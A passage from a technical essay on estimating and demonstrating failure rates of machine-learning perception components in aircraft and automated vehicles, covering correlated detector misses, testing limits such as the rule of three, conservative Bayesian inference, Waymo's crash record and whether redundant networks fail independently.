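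If the component persistently misses one sign in a hundred, it fails fifty times as often as its objective allows. To meet the objective, such signs would have to make up fewer than 2 in 10,000 encounters, and the average miss rate per image gives almost no information about whether they do.

Research on automated driving suggests that real detectors have lasting blind spots of this kind. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. For example, a distant black car is hard for lidar to detect because it absorbs the laser pulses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about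 75%, and the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after the detector misses it in 9 images in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, the probability of missing the vehicle in all 14 images of a given run would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if the detector cannot recognise that particular vehicle, it will miss it in all 14 images on every approach. Some analysts still assume independence. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), for example, uses this assumption to calculate how many images a detector needs to find a person.

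An alternative is to make the step from single images to sequences an explicit part of the safety case. *The missing link* (2021) does this with a "linking expression", which bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of the errors in individual images. Analysts may choose a different expression for each condition, since errors caused by precipitation, for instance, may cluster more than errors in dry weather. The binomial formula is one such expression, and it suits only conditions where analysts have shown that the errors are close to independent.

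Pai replies that engineers use the binomial formula only to set requirements, and must verify the finished component by testing it on realistic, correlated sequences. The original objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is itself one of the requirements, so a component that passes every test meets that objective.

This reply answers the concern about the aircraft's safety, provided that the engineers really do measure failures per sign, but it does not justify the limit of 0.1. Pai describes the derived requirements as the tolerable worst case, because random misses lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. But at a fixed average miss rate, independent misses are close to the best case for the vote, and correlated misses are far worse. A developer could stay within 0.1 throughout development and find out only in the final tests that the component fails hundreds of times more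 often than allowed.

The limit is reasonable as an early design target, but engineers should replace it as soon as they can count the misses on each approach from recorded sequences. In their tests, they also have to count approaches, not images. Pai calculates that checking the miss rate takes at least 26,393 independent samples, and that 26,393 consecutive images would come from only about 2,200 approaches.

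### Estimates from an operational profile

Pai works down from the objective to the network. Researchers can also start with a trained network and estimate its failure probability from data. Those who do so call P(x) the operational profile, a term from software testing. This is difficult with images, because so many are possible that almost no exact image will recur.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct answer. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs will fall in it during operation and test the model on random inputs from it to find the share of wrong answers. They multiply these two figures for each cell and add up the products to estimate the overall failure probability. In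 effect, the method tests many slight variations of each known example and gives more weight to the common ones.

In Dong and colleagues' simplest example, an input consists of two numbers and there are 62,500 cells. If all cells count equally, the model is wrong 0.30% of the time. Weighting them by the operational profile raises the figure to 0.49%, because the errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common. For images, they first use another network to compress each image into a few numbers, then examine only a sample of the cells. They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs.

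One of the method's seven stated assumptions is especially troublesome for safety. Where a cell contains no labelled example, Dong and colleagues treat the model's majority answer as correct. They acknowledge that this fails where the model performs very badly. If a network always misses half-shaded signs, and no labelled example falls in the relevant cells, the method will count those misses as correct answers. It is therefore least dependable for the persistent errors that a vote over several images would not correct.

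The estimate is open to doubt even in the two-number example, where the model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, almost four times the estimated 0.49%. If the test points came from the operational profile, their error rate would estimate the same quantity, so either the test set was too small or unrepresentative, or the cells concealed some errors. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, less than a hundredth of a percentage point above the estimate, so it reflects none of this doubt. The estimates are more convincing as a way to compare versions of a model. On the wheeled robot, for example, they indicated that training against small image disturbances could reduce reliability, because it lowered the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81.

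Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use coarser divisions that an engineer can name, such as rain at night. They tested a detector on 24,650 people in street images, and it found 65% of them. The sample was so large that the pooled estimate looked almost certain. In fog at dawn or dusk, however, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. Combined with a neutral starting assumption, that result gives an estimate of 25%, which is far less certain. Their method updates the estimates as field data arrive. If it is unclear which situation the vehicle was in, the method splits the evidence, so one failure might count as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

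Such differences between situations also help explain why successive images fail together, since all the images from one approach share the same fog. Suppose a system applied the rule of 6 detections in 12 images to this detector, and misses were independent within each situation. At the pooled miss rate of 35%, the system would fall short of 6 detections about 8% of the time. At the 75% estimated for fog, it would fall short about 95% of the time. The estimate for fog rests on very few people, but engineers who had only the pooled figure would see no reason to collect more data in fog.

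The operational profile is also uncertain, particularly before a product enters service. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language models, estimates a failure probability for each kind of input and combines the results over a range of plausible profiles. A short record of past use cannot justify a single profile. The same method would suit a vehicle whose makers can only guess how much fog it will meet, and the safety assessment would then use a range of failure probabilities instead of one precise number.

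### Failure estimates that change in operation

A vehicle can also revise its estimate of the probability of failure while it is moving. Researchers often use a Bayesian network for this, which is a diagram in which arrows connect related events and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events with arrows leading into it. When the vehicle observes one event, such as heavy traffic, it updates the probabilities of the others.

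Unlike a fault tree, a Bayesian network does not need independent basic events. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models a car with two sensors. Dense traffic can disturb one sensor directly and also hide objects from the other. The paper's fault tree for the same car leaves out this link.

They warn, however, that the probabilities in such a diagram can mislead designers who take every correlation for a cause. In one illustration, a camera detects objects better in strong light, so an engineer might decide to brighten every image. Doing so would raise the rate of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, because the good results came from the weather, not the brightness.

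In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) add the errors of a learned component to a Bayesian network. They simulate a platoon in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven lead vehicle. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs. A method called SafeML then compares the pixel values of each image with those of training images from the class the neural network chose. If the red, green or blue values differ significantly at the 1% level, SafeML flags the neural network's answer as unreliable. The Bayesian network combines this flag with speed, distance and sensor quality to calculate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

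Without SafeML, the system could rate "fully safe" as the most probable state, at 42%, even when the network had misread the sign and the vehicle was breaking the real limit. When SafeML raised a flag, critical failure became the most probable state, at 54% if the vehicle was keeping to the limit the network had read and 42% if it was not. The vehicle then fell back on simpler cruise control.

The response is sensible, but 54% is not a measured failure probability. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list eight flagged images, and six have the same figure. SafeML passes on only a yes or a no, and everything else comes from the vehicle's situation and the probability tables in the diagram. The network had read two of the eight signs correctly. SafeML also misses some errors, since the network can misread an image that resembles the training data. Most of the tests used images that the network had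 already misread, so they do not measure how often false alarms would occur in ordinary driving.

A changing estimate also cannot replace the fleet average that a safety objective limits. A flag can help a vehicle slow down at the right moment, but to claim credit for it in a fault tree, engineers would need to know how often it appears when the network is wrong and how often the fallback then prevents harm.

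### An assurance level instead of a number

The opposing view is that a learned component should have only a development assurance level, as software does, and no failure probability. In an example from TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *WG 114 TechTalk 2 Casestudy*, a network that reads runway signs needs level D if it only announces them to a pilot who is fully in charge. It needs level C if the system can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and level A or B if it supports fully autonomous taxiing.

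This view deserves to be taken seriously. The same formula would apply to ordinary programs, and aviation manages without it for those. A number can also create false confidence. Once an analyst enters 5 × 10⁻⁵ in a fault tree, it looks as trustworthy as a relay's failure rate, although it depends on an independence assumption that Pai admits is untrue.

The comparison with software does not hold, however, for errors that developers know about and accept. Pai's network may miss a sign in one image out of ten and still meet its requirements, whereas the developers of a flight program do not plan for it to give a wrong answer one time in ten. If analysts leave this miss rate out of the fault tree, they are in effect setting it to zero. To judge whether 6 detections in 12 images are enough, or how much a second camera would help, they also need a figure for how often the component fails, which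 an assurance level does not provide.

A learned component should therefore have both a level and a failure probability. The level can govern the work on the data, the training and the ordinary code around the model. The probability should refer to whole encounters rather than single images, and to a stated operating domain, with separate figures for conditions such as fog. A test programme could plausibly measure this probability for a minor failure condition like the missing taxi warning. The same definition applies to an objective of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but engineers would need far more evidence to support a figure that low.

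## How low a failure rate can testing support?

A test programme can support an objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, but not one of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers can show this with a short calculation before they run any tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each operation, and the operations are independent. It then completes n operations without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen a clean run can ask which values of p would have made it surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if its probability is 5% or less, so the limit is the value of p at which

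(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n independent operations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same bound for automated driving. At 99.99% confidence, the bound is about 9.2/n. The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure.

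The sign detector in the aircraft braking system may fail in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Showing this by testing takes about 15,000 operations with no failures, about 23,700 with one failure, or about 31,500 with two. A detector that only just meets the objective has a 5% chance of completing 15,000 operations without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly thirty times lower than the objective.

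The operations also have to be independent and typical of those in service. A hundred runs past the same sign on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one. The test has to include airports, weather and light in roughly the proportions that aircraft will meet.

### Why testing alone cannot reach 10⁻⁹

To support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years.

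Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, the expected time to the first failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies on test.

They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The second is to test faster than real time. For a system that receives one input a day, this reduces the expected test time to 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight control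 system handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of another billion.

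A good development process does not fill this gap. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system in each of n earlier projects, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand would give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next one. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Few methods have even that record, because nobody has measured whether the earlier systems were ultra-reliable.

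Computing has since become much cheaper, and engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has moved the limits of what testing can support. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. For example, InnoCube's simulator left out a reaction-wheel delay, which no number of simulated manoeuvres would have revealed.

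Marking the results is especially expensive for learned perception because people usually have to label the images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safe enough, measured by deaths. Even under their most favourable assumptions, which include one image every ten metres and five minutes of minimum-wage labour per image, the test would need 1.5 trillion images and cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They also examined whether redundant networks could reduce the testing needed, which depends on how independently the networks fail.

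Littlewood and Strigini defend numerical objectives for software, which some engineers have concluded from such results are pointless. Even a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves about a one in ten chance of a failure over the life of a large fleet, which they consider a reasonable requirement for one system among many. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Theirs is the better position, because a rate that nobody can demonstrate is a reason to lower the claim or redesign the system so that it does not depend on the rate, and both require a number to compare.

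### What 26,393 images show

Pai's sample size for the sign detector, 26,393 images, is larger than the 15,000 operations from the rule of three. It answers a different question, however. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on a sample is likely to be from the true average. To keep the difference within a tolerance ε, except with probability δ, the test needs at least

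n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 per image and the 0.124 at which the component would reach its objective. With δ = 10⁻³, the formula gives 26,393.

If the network misses the sign in 10% of these images, engineers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%. This per-image rate does not determine how often the network misses the same sign in 7 of 12 successive images. If every image comes from a different approach, the sample contains no sequences from which to estimate that frequency. If the images instead come in sets of 12, they are not independent and cover roughly 2,200 approaches. Even if the component confirmed the sign on every approach, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.4 × 10⁻³ on its failure probability, seven times the objective.

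The parameter δ is the probability that the sample leads the engineers to a wrong conclusion, and it is unrelated to how often the component fails. Its value is also easy to misread because Pai chose 10⁻³ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective.

Engineers could apply Hoeffding's inequality to whole operations instead, but it is very inefficient for rare failures. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would require 380 million operations. At the same 99.9% confidence, about 35,000 operations without a failure would show that the failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more operations than necessary when the error rate is close to zero because it has to hold for any true rate, including 50%.

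### Combining tests with prior belief

The rule of three ignores everything engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. Nobody can justify the exact shape of such a distribution, and the result depends heavily on that shape when a test produces no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for automated vehicles. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound that no real vehicle could beat. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

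Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is no higher than p, where p is above the goal. After n operations without a failure, the worst distribution puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. The confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the sign detector, the objective p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the goal is a hundred times lower, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, and engineers are 90% confident before the test that the detector meets it. Their odds are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The probability of completing 3,800 operations without a failure is about 99% for a detector at the goal and about 47% for one just above the objective. A clean run is therefore 2.1 times as likely from a detector at the goal, which raises the odds to about 19 to 1.

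The same formula applies to Zhao and colleagues' driving case. The claim is that an automated car has no more fatal events per mile than American drivers had in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The goal is again a rate a hundred times lower.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Clean taxi operations for 95% confidence | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
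| 90% | 3,800 | 69 million |
| 50% | 14,900 | 273 million |
| 10% | 26,000 | 476 million |
| Rule of three, no prior belief | 15,000 | 275 million |

Strong prior belief reduces the testing needed by three quarters, but most of the final confidence then comes from that belief. In the first row, the test raises confidence only from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could be based on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods, and on the record of similar systems. For conventional software, assessors can sometimes argue that a program probably has no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for automated driving because the software relies on imperfect learned components. Prior confidence of 90% in a network by itself would be hard to defend.

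Even with this method, the strictest objective, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, remains impractical to demonstrate by testing. An assessor who was already 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 10¹¹ hours would still need about 750 million failure-free hours to claim 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim below the engineering goal, here 10⁻¹¹ per hour, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

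A death during the test greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. For a somewhat stricter claim, 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a death. After one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles. An almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the worst distribution now places the 90% at the floor, where the death counts most heavily against it.

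Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either allow a manoeuvre or intervene. If its log counts failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms, an assessor who is trying to be conservative can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

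### What 271 million driverless miles support

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes one of the largest records of a learned controller in public use. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. They were in about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected under the company's benchmark for human drivers on comparable streets.

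With counts this large, chance cannot explain the difference. The choice of benchmark matters more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

There were 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the benchmark of about 58. A count of 3 could come from a true average as high as 8.8, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. The record therefore also supports this claim for the five areas together.

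The record supports weaker claims about each area separately. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in these crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, since none occurred there. By the rule of three, 67 million miles without such a crash in Los Angeles give an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. The 8.6 million miles in Atlanta give a bound of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far in Atlanta without such a crash.

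Deaths are rarer still. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal events over Waymo's 271 million miles, so even zero fatal events would fall just short of showing parity at 95% confidence. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison and does not report deaths separately. Zhao and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that showing a fatality rate 20% better than that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, about 18 times Waymo's total. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely only if we assume that the two move together.

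The record also falls far short of showing that a system meets aviation's strictest objective, which applies to catastrophic failure conditions. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, the record amounts to about 14 million hours. Even with no failures of any kind, that would support an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, about two hundred times the objective.

### Updates and new surroundings

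All these calculations assume that the system and its operating conditions do not change. Waymo's total combines every hardware and software release. This is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety, but it does not establish the failure rate of the latest release. Waymo approves each release through a separate safety case.

Strictly, an update resets the count of failure-free operations to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, so a long failure-free record before the fix does not bound the rate after it. Retraining a network is a more sweeping change than most fixes, because it can alter the response to any input. Suppose an operator with 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, retrained a controller every month. Each version would fly about 300,000 hours, enough to support a bound of 10⁻⁵ failures per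 hour at best.

Engineers can carry evidence across an update if they have grounds to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong that belief has to be. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim of parity with human drivers. The new version then needs the following miles without a death to support the same claim:

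| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from the start. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had a direct 90% belief that the old version met its goal, but has only an indirect belief about the new one. If engineers can justify the direct belief for the new version too, they may do better to assess it from scratch. More miles in the old version do not always help either, because beyond a certain point they mainly strengthen the possibility that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not.

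The same table applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city, if confidence in the update is replaced by confidence that the new city is no more dangerous. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in places without appreciable snow, so it is not evidence about freeways or winter roads. Results can differ even between similar cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Police-reportable crashes were 68% less frequent than for human drivers overall, but more frequent in Austin.

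Counting operations separately for each condition shows how much of the evidence still applies at a different airport. Suppose the sign detector completes 15,000 operations without a failure, 1% of them in fog. Those 150 foggy operations support only the claim that the failure probability in fog is at most 2%. At an airport with fog in 10% of operations, the record would therefore not rule out fog alone contributing 2 × 10⁻³ to the failure probability, which is ten times the objective.

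One response is to increase exposure gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that bases each stage of deployment on a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure over a limited period ahead. If a small fleet operates without failure, that justifies deploying a larger one. This limits the harm if the initial belief was wrong, but the first vehicles still enter service based on that belief.

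## Do separately trained models fail independently?

Adding a second network could greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a car's perception is safe enough, but the reduction depends on how independently the two networks fail. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that showing this directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. They also calculated that if either network can detect a road user without the other, and the two fail independently, testing them separately takes about 52 million images in total. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.01, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the total rises to 37 billion.

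Software engineers once hoped for a similar saving from N-version programming. Separate teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. Two such programs control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

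*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

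Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected under independence.

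Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared mistake does not always produce shared failures. Four students wrongly assumed that, at limited precision, comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

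Redundancy still helped a great deal. According to the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore reduced the risk of having no correct answer by a factor of 54. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been well over a thousand.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The result may not apply elsewhere, since the programs had at most about a thousand lines and most of the programmers had little work experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The experiment is good evidence against assuming independence, but engineers cannot use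 it to predict how large the overlap will be in another system.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, show how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write to a specification that would fail on x. This proportion measures how hard the input is. If two programs are a random sample from that population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs met in operation gives

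P(both fail) = Σ P(x) · θ(x)² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the failure probability of an average program. If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be the square of this mean. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In Knight and Leveson's data, the variance accounts for almost all of the joint failure probability.

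Suppose that each version fails with probability 0.1 in 1% of situations and never fails in the rest. Its overall failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if failures were independent. This is because a failure of one version means the situation is one of the hard 1%, where the other also fails with probability 0.1. Adding a third version lowers the probability that all fail to 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁹ under independence. The third version still helps more than it would under a beta-factor model, in which a third channel barely lowers the probability that all fail.

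Rare failures are not necessarily independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ on average, and no more than a tenth of the possible versions fail on any given input. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

Voting can even do harm, because adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of the possible versions get wrong. However many versions take part, the vote will fail about as often as such inputs occur.

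The same model applies to networks if θ(x) is the proportion of all the networks developers might train for a task that would get input x wrong. A No Entry sign half in shadow may be hard for most of these networks because the image contains little information about the sign. In that case, two developers who share nothing except the task will still produce networks that tend to miss the same signs.

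The formula describes an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, or always on the same ones. The formula gives engineers a reason not to assume independence, but they have to measure how often the two models they have built fail together.

### Forcing the versions to differ

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(x) for one and θ_B(x) for the other, and

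P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. Suppose each method has trouble in 1% of situations, as in the example above. The joint failure probability depends on how far the hard situations overlap:

| Overlap between the two sets of hard situations | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| Complete | 10⁻⁴ |
| Half | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
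| As much as chance would produce | 10⁻⁶ |
| None | 0 |

On average, a mixed pair can't fail together more often than the worse of the two same-method pairs. But it can fail together more often than the better one, so if one method is much more reliable, using it twice may be safer than mixing.

Using different development methods reduces shared failures only if it changes which inputs are hard for each model. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. Later development work can also undo diversity. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make versions more reliable but also more alike. Two developers of neural networks would risk this if they retrained on the same list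 of failures from service.

### Measured correlations between networks

For two networks that each fail with a small probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

The correlation ρ plays nearly the same role here as a beta factor. With ρ = 0.5 and p = 10⁻³, the joint failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the second network only halves the risk. The joint probability gets close to the 10⁻⁶ of independent networks only if ρ is about 10⁻³ or less.

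Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired small networks that classified handwritten letters or everyday photographs. They varied whether the two networks learned from the same images, had the same number of layers, and used the same method for setting their starting weights, and they repeated each combination ten times. Changing the number of layers or the method for setting the weights made almost no difference. Separate training images lowered the correlation, but not below 0.57. For comparison, the correlation was 0.59 for programs 8 and 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment, one of the worst pairs in that study.

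A lower correlation did not make the pairs safer. The share of images on which both networks were wrong follows from the correlation and the average error rate:

| Images | Data, layers and starting weights | Error correlation | Each network wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All the same | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | All different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
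| Photographs | All the same | 0.73 | 28% | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs | All different | 0.65 | 34% | 26% | 11% |

Training the networks on separate data made their failures less correlated but also made each network less accurate. The loss of accuracy cancelled the benefit for letters and outweighed it for photographs. Because a developer can lower the correlation by making both networks worse, an assessor should ask for the joint failure rate.

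The researchers also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. Where both were most uncertain, the correlation fell to about 0.25 when the networks had been trained on separate images. Where both were confident, it was close to 1. If that pattern holds for larger networks, comparing their answers or checking their confidence will miss many of the shared errors. Comparing answers is even less effective for a sign detector than for a letter reader, because two networks that miss a sign both report no sign, while two that misread a letter may give different wrong answers.

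Training the networks to differ helped only a little. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that applied when one network gave weight to the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

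Giving the networks different inputs had a larger effect. In another test, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was 0.24. A typical network was wrong on 25% of the digits, and all five were wrong on only 3%, a reduction by a factor of about eight. When five networks saw identical pictures of letters, a typical network was wrong on 9% and all five were wrong on 4%, a reduction by a factor of about two. If the networks viewing the digits had failed independently, all five would have been wrong on only 0.1% of them.

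These experiments used toy problems with error rates of around 10% or more. Their correlations should not be used in a fault tree, because a network that fails once in a thousand encounters may have a different pattern of errors. But the experiments do show that training networks separately is not enough to make their failures independent.

### Different algorithms and better measures

The networks in that study were similar, with two convolutional layers in one and three in the other. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared more varied algorithms. On photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of decision-tree methods and simpler networks. The errors of two decision-tree methods were also highly correlated. Changing the family of algorithm may help where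 adding a layer does not, although the other family may be much less accurate at the task.

Li and colleagues found more widespread correlations among the errors of eight language models that shared the same general design, the transformer, and had been trained further to classify financial news. They also trained eight models to predict house prices, withholding a different piece of information from each. The errors remained moderately to strongly correlated, especially when the missing information was unimportant and the models still shared the best predictors, location and income. Giving two channels different sets of inputs therefore offers little protection if both depend mainly on the same input.

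Most of these measurements treat each image as having one right answer, but an image from a car's camera may contain twenty objects. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for several detectors that work together. For each image, they calculate the share of objects that at least one detector gets right and the share that all of them get right, counting false detections as errors too. They call the first share, averaged over all images, coverage and the second certainty, and any voting rule must perform between the two.

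Suppose two detectors each get 90% of objects right. If their errors are independent, at least one detector is right on 99% of objects (coverage) and both are right on 81% (certainty). If they fail on exactly the same objects, both measures are 90% and the second detector adds nothing. Earlier measures counted a whole image as wrong if a detector made any error in it, so they could not distinguish these cases well in crowded scenes. Nagao and Machida tested their measures in a driving simulator, with different detectors or several cameras on one vehicle, and used them to choose combinations whose errors complement each other.

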